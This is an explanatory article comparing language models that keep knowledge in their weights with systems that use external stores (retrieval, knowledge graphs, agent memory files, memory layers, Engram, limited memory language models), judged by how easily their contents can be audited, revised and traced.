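# Neural models with external structured knowledge stores: how they compare with purely parametric models in auditing, revision and failure

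## Where can an AI system keep what it knows?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its input. During training, a program runs the network over a huge body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjusts the weights to improve that prediction slightly. The network learns facts in the process. A trained model can complete "Napoleon was born in" with "Ajaccio" without consulting a reference work. The knowledge a network can recall from its weights alone is called parametric knowledge.

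An AI system can also keep facts outside the network in an external store, a set of entries that it reads, and may also write, while it runs. The entries might be passages from an encyclopedia, rows of a table, or notes that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) saved for later use. A language model with a store still has plenty of knowledge in its parameters, so the two kinds of storage overlap. How a developer divides knowledge between them affects what an auditor can see, how someone corrects or deletes a fact, and how the system fails.

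### Recall from the weights

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents content in such a way that similar contents get similar lists. Each layer of the network then adds to the numbers in the list. Researchers who study networks' internals interpret certain directions in this space of numbers as features. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares a feature to a slider whose position records how strongly some property is present.

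Beckmann's example is the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head, which moves information between tokens, carries the feature for "Michael" to the token "Jordan". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time, combines the two names into a single feature for the person. A second multiplication in the same MLP then switches on features such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another attention head carries these features to the last token, where the network predicts "basketball".

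The recall happens in that second multiplication. If $x_i$ is the strength of input feature $i$, and $W_i$ is the row of weights that belongs to it, the output is

$$y = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n.$$

When the Michael Jordan feature is strong and the others are near zero, $y$ is roughly a scaled copy of one row. That row acts as a stored list of associations with Michael Jordan, and in the simplest case each weight stores one association. Networks can also learn false associations in training, and these are stored the same way, which is partly why Beckmann prefers the term "feature recall" to "factual recall".

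This picture is idealised, because real networks represent far more features than they have neurons. Each feature therefore spreads over many neurons, and a fact rarely has its own dedicated weight. Researchers also disagree about where facts are stored. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites intervention experiments that point to the MLP layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed this for GPT-type models but found that Qwen models store factual associations more in their attention components.

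*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) questions the row-by-row picture. The researchers trained a one-layer network to memorise random pairings of subjects and attributes. The facts ended up in the subjects' embeddings, and the MLP selected the requested attribute. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the same MLP worked immediately on new pairings, which it could not have done if it had stored a list of the old facts. A one-layer network is much simpler than a commercial model, but the result shows that someone who wants to inspect one fact in the weights has no agreed place to look.

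### From weights to stores

Each entry in an external store has an address. The store may hold undivided text, or it may be structured, with separate entries that have explicit parts and links. The most common structured entry is a triple, a fact written as a subject, relation and value, such as (Napoleon, born in, Ajaccio). A knowledge graph is a set of triples viewed as a network, with things as nodes and relations as links.

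Forbus, in *The importance of knowledge bases for artificial intelligence in science*, breaks the sentence "Paris is a city in the country of France" into five statements: node N1 is a city, node N2 is a country, N1 has the name "Paris", N2 has the name "France", and N1 lies in N2. Because the name is separate from the thing it names, a second town called Paris can have a node of its own. Forbus values such symbols partly because people can read them and check what a system holds.

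In any store, retrieval means finding the entries relevant to a query and passing them to the model. An entry's provenance is the record of who or what wrote it, when, and from which other entries.

| Type of system | Where the knowledge sits |
|---|---|
| Weights only | In the trained network, which looks nothing up |
| Vector memory | In lists of numbers that the network writes and reads directly, without putting them into words |
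| Agent notes | In files, user profiles and records of past work that an agent writes and later rereads |
| Text retrieval | In a collection of documents, from which a search step passes a few passages to the model |
| Knowledge graph | In triples, which a model or an ordinary program looks up and chains together |

Past the last row lie systems with no neural network at all, in which a logic program reasons over hand-written statements.

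Vector memory is hard to place on this range. *NextMem* (2026) describes it as an encoder that compresses a text into a much shorter series of vectors, which the model later reads alongside its ordinary input. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists compactness as a main advantage and describes MemoryLLM, which keeps a fixed set of such vectors at every layer of the network, so the store is inside the model. Another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), classifies learned memory modules as parametric memory, along with methods that edit the weights.

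Knowledge can also move from an external store into a model's weights. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a language model reads retrieved evidence ahead of time and acts as a teacher. Training then adjusts a small add-on module until the same model, without the evidence, makes predictions close to the teacher's. The module turned 21% fewer of the model's correct answers into wrong ones than a module trained to imitate a retriever. Users benefit because the system no longer has to search, but auditing becomes harder because readable passages have turned into weights. Other researchers instead try to train models that leave facts out of the weights from the start.

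### Hand-built knowledge, neural networks and the return of the store

Knowledge stores are older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. Each rule paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out when the pattern matched the facts of the case. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, and within its specialty it performed about as well as experts.

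MYCIN did badly outside that domain. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that when a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first because the advice did not include treating the diarrhoea. When given the name of a newly discovered bacterium, the program returned "unrecognized response". McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually give no sign of having reached their limits.

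Upkeep also took a lot of work. XCON, an expert system that configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years. About half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), and the program was becoming harder to change.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to cure the brittleness of AI programs by giving them more knowledge. They argued that people fall back on general knowledge when their special expertise runs out, and that programs need to be able to do the same. Their project, Cyc, set out to write common sense down by hand. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that ten years of work, totaling 100 person-years, had produced about a million axioms, including one that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy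 AI*, put the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions.

Cyc is close to ideal for an auditor because it produces a step-by-step trace of every argument, with the provenance of each fact and rule. But reasoning is slow in a language rich enough to express ordinary human statements. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row before the team switched it off and left the work to over 1,100 specialised reasoners.

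Opinions of Cyc differ. Lenat and Marcus recommend combining its approach with language models, though Lenat founded the project and is not a neutral judge. Liu, in *Cyc*, calls it a failure that cost $200 million and produced no evidence of general intelligence. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), reporting from a workshop of more than 50 researchers in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, are less critical. They consider it an open question whether hand-built common sense is needed, but they credit neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs with much of the progress on Cyc's intended uses, such as translation and speech understanding.

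Knowledge graphs are much less expressive than Cyc but larger. Allen, Stork and Groth (2023), in *Knowledge Engineering Using Large Language Models*, attribute their rise to the web, which brought shared data standards and, later, programs that extract facts from text. The graphs behind commercial search engines hold billions of nodes, as Forbus notes, but they mostly record facts about particular people, places and products, and they lack rules for inferring new facts.

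Language models then removed the need to write entries, since training on text gave them broader knowledge than any team had written down. But they lost what the hand-built systems did well. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) wrote that such a model cannot easily revise what it has memorised, gives little insight into its predictions, and may state falsehoods. They addressed these problems by giving the model a store again. Earlier systems had paired networks with retrieval, mostly to extract answers from a passage; Lewis and colleagues extended the idea to models that write free text.

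They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding $d(z)$ for each passage $z$. A second network turns the question $x$ into an embedding $q(x)$. The system ranks passages by how well the two lists of numbers match:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right).$$

The model then reads the question with the best passages and writes an answer. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge, Lewis and colleagues' system got 44.5% of answers exactly right. The best model without a store in the comparison got 36.6%, although it had 11 billion weights and their system's answer-writing network had 400 million.

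### Three things that may or may not be legible

Something is legible if a person or a separate monitoring model can read it without special decoding. In a system with a store, legibility has to be judged separately for the content of an entry, the query that fetched it, and the use the model made of it. People often overlook this and call the whole system legible because its entries are.

The 2020 system stores Wikipedia text, which anyone can read, but its query is an embedding. An auditor can list the passages it retrieved but cannot read what the search was for, because the query is not in words.

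It is even harder to tell how the system uses the passages it retrieves. On questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was right 11.8% of the time. A passage may have held a clue in some of these cases, but in others the answer must have come from the weights, and the finished text looks the same either way. In another test, the model wrote a quiz clue that named two novels by Hemingway. The design let the researchers track how strongly each passage influenced each token. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had the most influence as the title began, and then its influence faded. The answer-writing network could complete the title without any passage, so the source had apparently shifted from the store to the weights partway through the title.

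A reader who knows Cyc's logical language can read its assertions, queries and reasoning traces. When a language model sends a written query to a knowledge graph, a reader can read the query and the graph's contents but can't see how the model uses what it retrieves. With a vector memory, a reader can't read the contents or the queries, or see how the model uses the results.

### A small medical store

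In a fictional example, a hospital keeps a store of facts about drugs. Three of its entries concern drug A, drug B and an enzyme, E, that the body uses to clear drugs from the blood.

| Entry | Triple | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (drug A, inhibits, enzyme E) | Study 1; a curator entered it on 10 January |
| 2 | (enzyme E, breaks down, drug B) | Study 2; a curator entered it on 2 February |
| 3 | (drug A, interacts with, drug B) | Entries 1 and 2; a program inferred it on 3 February |

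Entry 3 is a derived entry, which a program or person has inferred or summarised from other entries, so it depends on them. The reasoning is that if A blocks the enzyme that removes B, B builds up in a patient who takes both.

Now suppose a doctor asks a network with no store, and it gives the same correct answer, "A interacts with B". The doctor cannot tell whether the answer came from that sentence in the training data, from combining the two studies, or from a guess based on drugs with similar names. Asking for a source may not help, because the network generates that reply too. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who, in ChatGPT's early days, asked it for a reference and received a convincing citation to a journal article that did not exist.

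If study 1 later proves fraudulent, the hospital can search the provenance column to find entry 1 and, through it, entry 3. Model weights have no such column. Chen (2023) adds in *Large Knowledge Model* that even a small change to the weights can have wide and unpredictable effects, whereas changes to a knowledge graph tend to stay local. However, entry 3 will remain in the store unless a person or program follows the link and removes it.

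Most hospitals would put a language model in front of the store so that doctors could ask questions in plain English. The entries would stay as readable as before. But if the model retrieves entry 3 and then answers "A interacts with B", it might have given the same answer from its weights without the store, and the provenance of entry 3 does not show whether the model relied on that entry.

Triples also leave out details. Chaudhri and colleagues consider them too weak for biomedicine, where a drug may raise or lower a gene's activity depending on the context. Entry 1, for example, does not record the dose at which study 1 observed the effect. If A inhibits E only at doses that no patient takes, entry 3 is a false alarm, but a reviewer who reads all three entries carefully will find nothing wrong with them.

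## How does a neural model read from and write to a structured store?

The curators of the fictional hospital typed their entries themselves. That is too slow for an archive of thousands of documents or an agent that works all day, so in many newer systems a language model writes the store as well as reading it. The model may build a graph of facts from documents or keep notes on its own past work. In other designs, training fills a table of numbers inside the network. A person can follow each process only until it switches from words to numbers, and that point differs between designs.

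### Turning documents into a graph

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the kind of text retrieval that Lewis and colleagues built, works when a few passages contain the answer. It fails on a question such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", because no single passage contains the themes. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) presents GraphRAG, a system designed for such questions.

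GraphRAG first splits the documents into chunks. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities in it, such as people, places and organisations, and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. It can also list claims, such as dates and events. Longer chunks require fewer calls to the model, but the model misses more of what appeared early in the chunk.

Edge and colleagues illustrate this step with a short news item about NeoChip, a chipmaker whose shares have just begun trading. According to the item, Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016. In the extracted entry, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. The item doesn't give an end date for the ownership, so that part of the entry is a guess. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not be explicit in the text. Both the item and the entry are in plain English,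 so a reviewer can catch the addition, but only by comparing the two.

Next, the system merges duplicates. Edge and colleagues' version treats two entities as the same only if their names match exactly, so if the model extracts "NeoChip" from one chunk and "NC" from another, the graph gets two nodes for one company. The model condenses all the descriptions of a node into one, and the system weights each link by the number of times it found that relationship. Anyone can check the matching rule by hand, but the condensed description is harder to check because its sources may be scattered across many documents.

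A standard algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes, and keeps dividing those into smaller ones until no further split is possible. A person can read the list of members in each community, but the algorithm doesn't produce a written explanation of why they were grouped. The language model writes a report on each of the smallest communities, starting with the best-connected entities, and then reports on the larger ones. When the details of a larger community are too long for the model to read at once, the system replaces them with reports on the smaller communities within it.

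To answer a question about the whole collection, GraphRAG uses all the reports at a chosen level instead of searching for the relevant ones. It shuffles them into batches and has the model write a partial answer from each batch and score that answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. It discards answers that score 0 and passes the rest, best first, to the model, which writes the final answer.

A developer can log all of these texts, but an auditor may find it hard to trace a sentence in the final answer back to the evidence because five other texts may lie between them: a partial answer, a report on a large community, a report on a smaller one, a condensed description and an extracted description. The model wrote all five, as well as the final answer, and could have lost or added information in each.

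Other systems put only a small part of the graph in the prompt. LightRAG combines a search of the graph with a search by embeddings, and PathRAG selects chains of relations. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests EffiRAG, which uses the graph mainly as an index. Each entity and relation links to the chunk that supports it. EffiRAG turns the question into an embedding, finds the most similar records and chunks, and follows the records' links to further chunks. It then fills a prompt of at most 3,000 tokens, favouring items that cover parts of the question not yet covered. The prompt includes the original text as well as the selected relations, because a short relation can leave out a date, a negation, a condition or a doubt, just as the hospital's entry 1 left out the dose.

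An auditor can read EffiRAG's records, links and finished prompt, but the query is an embedding, as it was in the 2020 system.

### When is a graph worth its cost?

Edge and colleagues found that GraphRAG gave more comprehensive and more varied answers than ordinary retrieval to broad questions about collections of around a million tokens. A language model judged the answers, because such questions have no single correct answer.

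Graphs have done worse on narrower questions. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which graph retrieval was 13.4% less accurate than plain retrieval on Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge that Lewis and colleagues had used. The loss reached 16.6% on questions that needed up-to-date information. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, graphs improved results by 4.5%, but answers took 2.3 times as long on average. Xiang and colleagues argue that these tests understate what graphs can do, since even the harder questions mostly ask for a few facts in a row, such as who founded a certain company and where that person was born. Explaining why the company failed in a particular market would require connecting financial reports, competitors and regulation. They built a new benchmark with questions that demand more of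 this kind of reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues measured quality and cost using 20 documents from four fields and 120 questions that required comparing or combining documents. A language model judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed, and a system won only if its answer was judged better both times. EffiRAG cost $0.408 in language-model fees, including those for building the graph.

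| System compared with EffiRAG | EffiRAG won | Other system won | No consistent winner | Cost of other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 93 | 7 | 20 | $0.952 |
| PathRAG | 39 | 26 | 55 | $0.954 |
| EffiRAG with a graph built without a language model | 44 | 26 | 50 | $0.226 |
| Keyword and embedding search, no graph | 43 | 21 | 56 | $0.145 |
| Embedding search alone, no graph | 58 | 15 | 47 | $0.139 |

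The graph improved the answers, but plain search cost about a third as much and was at least as good on roughly half the questions. The cheaper graph, built from noun phrases, did about as well as keyword and embedding search when each was compared with EffiRAG, so it is not clear that it was worth even its lower cost. These were the kind of questions on which a graph should help most.

The test has other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues were evaluating their own system, a language model wrote the questions, and the collection had only 68 chunks. EffiRAG's score against LightRAG also depended on answer length. With ties counted as half a win, it was 0.858 overall but 0.682 on pairs of answers of similar length.

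Most of the expense of graph retrieval comes from having a language model read everything in advance, so costs rise quickly as the collection grows. With 72 documents, LightRAG cost $14.61. EffiRAG cost $3.24 because a cheap filter removed the chunks that seemed least informative before the language model read the rest. *TERAG* (2025) notes that even systems designed to produce a simpler graph, such as LightRAG, can use more tokens to build it.

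Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their system that removed the original passages from the prompt and left only the graph's records. This halved the cost, but the judge preferred the version with the passages in 195 of 240 decisions. In this test, the graph was better at finding evidence than at replacing it. This is their most useful result for auditing because it favors keeping the passages, which let an auditor trace what the model read to a place in a source document.

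### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent's store grows while the agent works, and much of what it encounters is not worth keeping. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, describe the process as a loop. At step $t$ the agent has a store $m_{t-1}$ and receives new evidence $e_t$, such as a remark from a user. It chooses an operation $o_t$, such as writing a new entry, merging two entries or revising an old one, and the store becomes

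$$m_t = \mathcal{T}(m_{t-1}, e_t, o_t),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the rule that carries out the operation. The agent may also decide that the evidence deserves no entry at all. Most systems then index the new entry, for example by computing its embedding, so that a later search can find it.

Each operation leaves a readable record if the entries are in words. The choice of operation is harder to follow because a language model usually makes it. For example, if a user picks Python for one prototype, the agent might wrongly record a lasting preference for Python, and that entry would look as sound as any other.

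Ma and colleagues tested how much five memory systems retained about 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits, skills, experiences and preferences. Agents using these systems did ordinary tasks during which the hidden facts might come up. A language model then tried to reconstruct those facts from the store alone. With access to the whole store, it scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did worse when it saw only the five entries that the system's own search returned for each fact, so an auditor who reads the whole store may find information that the agent's search would not have returned. An agent with no memory completed nearly every task, so an agent's good work is little evidence that its notes are good.

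Memory systems also differ in the form of their entries. *Agent memory*, a guide from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, compares the main types. In a fictional example, an agent at the hospital learns in March that Ana manages the pharmacy, and in June that Ben has taken over.

In a system of plain files, the agent opens a text file about the pharmacy and changes the name. A person can read and edit the same file, but over time it can collect current guidance, old decisions and guesses, with nothing to tell them apart.

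A fact list would hold a short statement, "Ana manages the pharmacy", which the system revises in June. Mem0 and LangMem work roughly like this. They extract facts from conversations, and LangMem can create, update, combine and delete entries as a conversation continues. Short statements are easy to read one at a time, but they may lack the context of the original conversation. For example, the entry might not show whether someone said Ana was the manager or the model inferred it from how she answered a question.

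In a store of linked notes, the pharmacy, Ana and Ben each have their own page, and the pages refer to each other. Basic Memory stores such pages as plain text files that both people and agents can edit, and it keeps an index for searching them. When Ben takes over, the agent may have to change three pages, and if it misses one, the pages will contradict each other.

A time-stamped graph keeps both facts and adds dates. (Ana, manages, pharmacy) holds from March to June, and (Ben, manages, pharmacy) holds from June on. Graphiti stores relations this way, with their provenance, so someone investigating a decision from April can find out who was in charge then. However, AAIF cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti keeps the history of relations but can overwrite a node's attributes. If the pharmacy's opening hours were an attribute, the old hours could be lost.

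The best documented of these systems is a file store from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a store appears to the agent as a folder, which it reads and writes with the same tools it uses for other files. Every read and write therefore appears in the session record. A developer can make a store read-only, for example to protect reference material that many agents share.

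Every change to a file creates a version that nobody can alter except to redact its content. The system keeps each version for 30 days, and keeps recent versions longer if the file is still in use. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* explains that each version's record shows whether the change created, modified or deleted the file, and whether a person, an agent's session or another program made it. If an agent made the change, the record identifies the session but not the person who started it. To learn why the agent wrote a note, an investigator has to read what happened in that session.

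A log of file reads is easier to interpret than a log of embedding searches, because an agent reading files opens them by name or searches for words.

### Rewriting a whole store between sessions

Notes that an agent writes piece by piece accumulate duplicates and contradictions. Consolidation means reworking the whole store, usually while the agent is idle. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched a feature for this on 6 May 2026.

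Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a research preview feature, also called dreams, that produces a new store from an existing one. In a dream, a Claude model reads the existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and writes the new store over minutes or hours. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds insights drawn from the transcripts. A developer can give general instructions, such as to focus on coding style. Instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so correcting one entry requires editing the new store directly.

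The dream leaves the original store untouched, so a developer can inspect the new store and discard it if needed. The system also keeps a transcript of the dream that shows a reviewer what the model read and wrote.

A careful review could still take a long time because a store can hold 10,000 files, and one merged note may draw on several old notes and dozens of transcripts. A dream can turn many first-hand entries into derived entries at once. Preferring the latest value can also cause errors. AAIF warns that a recent guess should not override an older decision that someone approved, and the date alone does not show which is which.

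In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose taking consolidation further. An agent would regularly replay its stored memories and train its core model on what is useful in them. The researchers expect this to improve the model's skills and reduce how often it needs to search. The store would then no longer show everything the agent had learned from its experience. Their position paper outlines a programme of research but does not test such a system.

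### Lookup tables inside the network

Some designs give the network a large table of its own. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three of a language model's MLP layers with memory layers. A memory layer holds $N$ pairs of keys and values, all of them lists of numbers. For each token, the network produces a query $q$, compares it with the keys $K$, and selects the few that match best:

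$$I = \text{the indices of the } k \text{ largest entries of } Kq, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I\, q), \qquad y = s V_I.$$

The softmax function turns the selected scores into weights that add up to 1. The output $y$ is the sum of the selected values, each multiplied by its weight.

Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so Berges and colleagues used a method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) that splits each key into two halves. Pairing 1,024 first halves with 1,024 second halves gives about a million keys. The network compares each half of its query with only 1,024 half-keys and then combines the best matches.

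A memory table with 128 billion weights let a model with 1.3 billion ordinary weights come close on factual questions to a 7-billion-weight model trained with ten times as much computation.

A memory layer resembles retrieval from a store, with a query, a search and a few results. But training sets its keys and values in the same way as the network's other weights, so the table still holds parametric knowledge. Limited memory language models, by contrast, learn to fetch facts from a database outside the network. An auditor can log which rows a memory layer used for "Napoleon was born in", but the rows contain no words. To work out what a row represents, the auditor has to study which inputs activate it and what happens when someone changes it, as with any other part of a network.

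The Chinese company DeepSeek has developed a table with a more legible query. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call it Engram. At each point in a text, the program takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after replacing variants such as capital letters with a standard form. For the phrase "Alexander the Great", if each word is one token, these are "the great" and "alexander the great". A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any input into a number, converts each sequence $g_n$ of $n$ tokens into a row number:

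$$z_{n,k} = \varphi_{n,k}(g_n), \qquad e_{n,k} = E_{n,k}[z_{n,k}].$$

Here $E_{n,k}$ is a table of trained vectors, and $k$ runs from 1 to 8 because the largest models use eight hash functions for each length. The program joins the 16 resulting vectors into one long vector $e$.

The same phrase can mean different things in different places, so a gate controls how much of $e$ enters the network:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)^\top\, \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

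The vector $h$, of length $d$, is the network's current representation of the token and carries information from earlier in the text. $W_K$ is a trained matrix, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the looked-up content does not fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and almost none of that content enters the network.

Anyone with the text and the formula can compute, without running the network, which rows Engram will fetch. This is not possible with a memory layer. Because Engram's rows are known in advance, the program can fetch them early from ordinary computer memory. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed text generation by less than 3%.

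People cannot read the table's contents, and phrases do not have separate entries. After standardisation the vocabulary has about 99,000 tokens, which allows roughly a million billion three-token sequences. The largest table in Cheng and colleagues' scaling experiments had ten million slots, so different phrases have to share rows. Using several hash functions makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows, but it also spreads each phrase's content over many rows that other phrases use. No single row holds the content for "Alexander the Great", and changing the rows that phrase uses would probably affect other phrases too.

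Engram seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of the loss may come from the disruption, since the network had never trained without the table, but it is hard to explain by disruption alone why the factual scores fell so much more.

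However, adding the table improved the model's reasoning more than its factual knowledge. The model with the table scored 55.9 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, compared with 50.9 for a model of the same size without one. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, the scores were 50.7 and 48.8. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary network uses its early layers to assemble familiar names, whereas a lookup supplies the phrase directly and leaves those layers free for other work. One earlier analysis found that a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales".

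The gates partly show how the network uses the table. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, they open at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But the model has eight gates for each token, and not all of them follow an interpretable pattern. The published pictures show the gates that matched phrases best.

*Memory Grafting*, by Cheng, Guan and colleagues, describes a related method in which the origin of the table's values is clearer. A second model processes common phrases in advance, and its internal vectors for those phrases become the values in the table. A developer could therefore record which phrase and which model produced each value, although the value itself would still be a list of numbers.

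The table below compares the designs by what they store, how the model retrieves it, who writes it and what a developer can log.

| Design | Form of the content | Form of the query | Who writes | What a developer can log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | Descriptions and reports in words | The user's question, put to all reports at one level | A language model, from documents | Every extraction, report and partial answer |
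| Graph as an index (EffiRAG) | Relations with links to original passages | An embedding of the question | A language model, from documents | Records and passages fetched, and the final prompt |
| Plain files (Anthropic's memory stores) | Text files | File names and word searches | Agents, people and other programs | Each read and write, and past versions for a limited time |
| Fact lists (Mem0, LangMem) | Short statements | Usually an embedding or keywords | A language model, from conversations | Entries added, changed and fetched |
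| Linked notes (Basic Memory) | Text pages that refer to each other | A text search or a link | Agents and people | Edits and pages opened |
| Time-stamped graph (Graphiti) | Relations with dates and provenance | A search over things, relations and dates | A program that extracts relations | Changes to relations, but not always to a node's attributes |
| Consolidation (Dreams) | A new store of text files | None; a model works through the old store and transcripts | A language model, between sessions | The old store, the new store and a transcript of the run |
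| Memory layer | Trained vectors | A vector inside the network | Training | Row numbers and their weights |
| Engram | Trained vectors in shared rows | The last two and three tokens | Training | Row numbers and gate values |

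## Can a model be trained to leave facts out of its weights?

A language model with an external store can still answer from its weights. To prevent this, some researchers change the training, aiming to teach the network to look facts up and give it little practice at recalling them.

### Training on lookups

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, introduced such a design, which later work calls a limited memory language model (LMLM). It leaves general knowledge in the weights and moves specific facts to a database. Their example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth. A network can constantly reuse the knowledge that everyone has a mother, a birthplace and a date of birth, but the date August 15, 1769 is useful for very little else.

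The first step is to mark the facts in the training text. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o insert lookups into a small sample of passages. Each lookup names a subject and a relation and gives the value. Because GPT-4o could see the whole passage, it sometimes wrote a lookup that no one could have formed from the preceding words. To filter these out, the researchers discarded the lookups whose subject or relation a second model predicted least accurately. They then trained a third model on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The lookups formed a database of 54.6 million triples.

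A small network could hardly memorise every triple in the database. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the largest LMLM that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch, which has 382 million weights, could store about 764 million bits. That is 14 bits per triple, even if the model stores nothing else, whereas identifying one of the database's 16.2 million values takes up to 24 bits.

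The second step is a change to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A language model's loss is normally a sum over every token $x_t$ of the training text, and a token adds more to it the less probable the model considered that token. Zhao and colleagues leave out a set of positions $M$, which contains the looked-up values and the markers that close the lookups:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

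Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for all the text before position $t$. The annotated sentence about Napoleon looks like this:

| Piece of training text | In the loss? | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary language |
| A marker that opens a lookup | Yes | When to look something up |
| "Napoleon", a separator, "Birth_Date" and a marker that requests the value | Yes | How to word the query |
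| "August 15, 1769", as the database returns it | No | Nothing |
| A marker that closes the lookup | No | Nothing |
| "August 15, 1769", as the original sentence has it | Yes | To use the value it has just received |

Suppose the model would give the date a probability of 1 in 1,000 without help. Ordinary training would add $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$ to the loss and adjust the weights to make the date more probable next time, which is how a network memorises. In the annotated sentence, the date first appears in a position excluded from the loss, and the model can copy it when it appears again. If the model gives the copied date a probability of 0.95, the date adds only about 0.05 to the loss, so training does little to store it in the weights.

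When the finished model writes a lookup, a program pauses it and searches the database for the triple with the most similar embedding. The program inserts that triple's value into the text, or the word "unknown" if nothing is similar enough, and the model continues writing. Anyone can read the query and the value, but the text that follows does not always match them. In one published sample about the footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up which club he had joined and received "Kawasaki Frontale", but wrote a date at that point in the sentence.

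### What the lookups gain

Zhao and colleagues had their models write short biographies and measured factual precision, the share of statements that a checker can confirm from a trusted source. The 382-million-weight LMLM scored 31.9%. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. The ordinary model is the fairer comparison, because Llama 2 had not been trained to follow instructions. When prompted for Itakura's biography, Llama 2 produced a story about a swordsman, so its score probably understates how much factual information its weights hold.

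The comparison with text retrieval was mixed. An LMLM with 355 million weights scored 23.9% on biographies, while OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size, given four Wikipedia passages with each prompt, scored 20.1%. On T-REx, a test in which the model completes a sentence with a missing fact, GPT-2 with retrieval scored 75.8% and the LMLM scored 58.7%. GPT-2 was trained on different data, so neither result isolates the effect of the design.

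Moving facts out of the weights did not seem to harm the models' general language ability. On five tests of language understanding, the ordinary model averaged 37.7% and the LMLM averaged 37.8%. But random guessing gives 30.7%, so models this small have little language ability that could be harmed.

An LMLM's database comes from its training text, which would be a further problem for an organisation that already has its own curated store, like the fictional hospital. *KARLA* instead starts with the user's existing knowledge base and generates training examples from it.

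### Queries without words

Readable lookups have to squeeze each fact into a subject, a relation and a value. The wording of relations also varies. Zhao and colleagues' database contains 8.5 million distinct relations, many of which must be different names for the same thing.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a list of numbers. When the model needs a fact, it writes a single marker. The program takes the model's hidden state at that marker, which is the list of numbers the network's last layer computes there, and searches for the most similar stored list. Each stored list is the key to a short piece of text copied from a source document. The program inserts that text, and the model continues.

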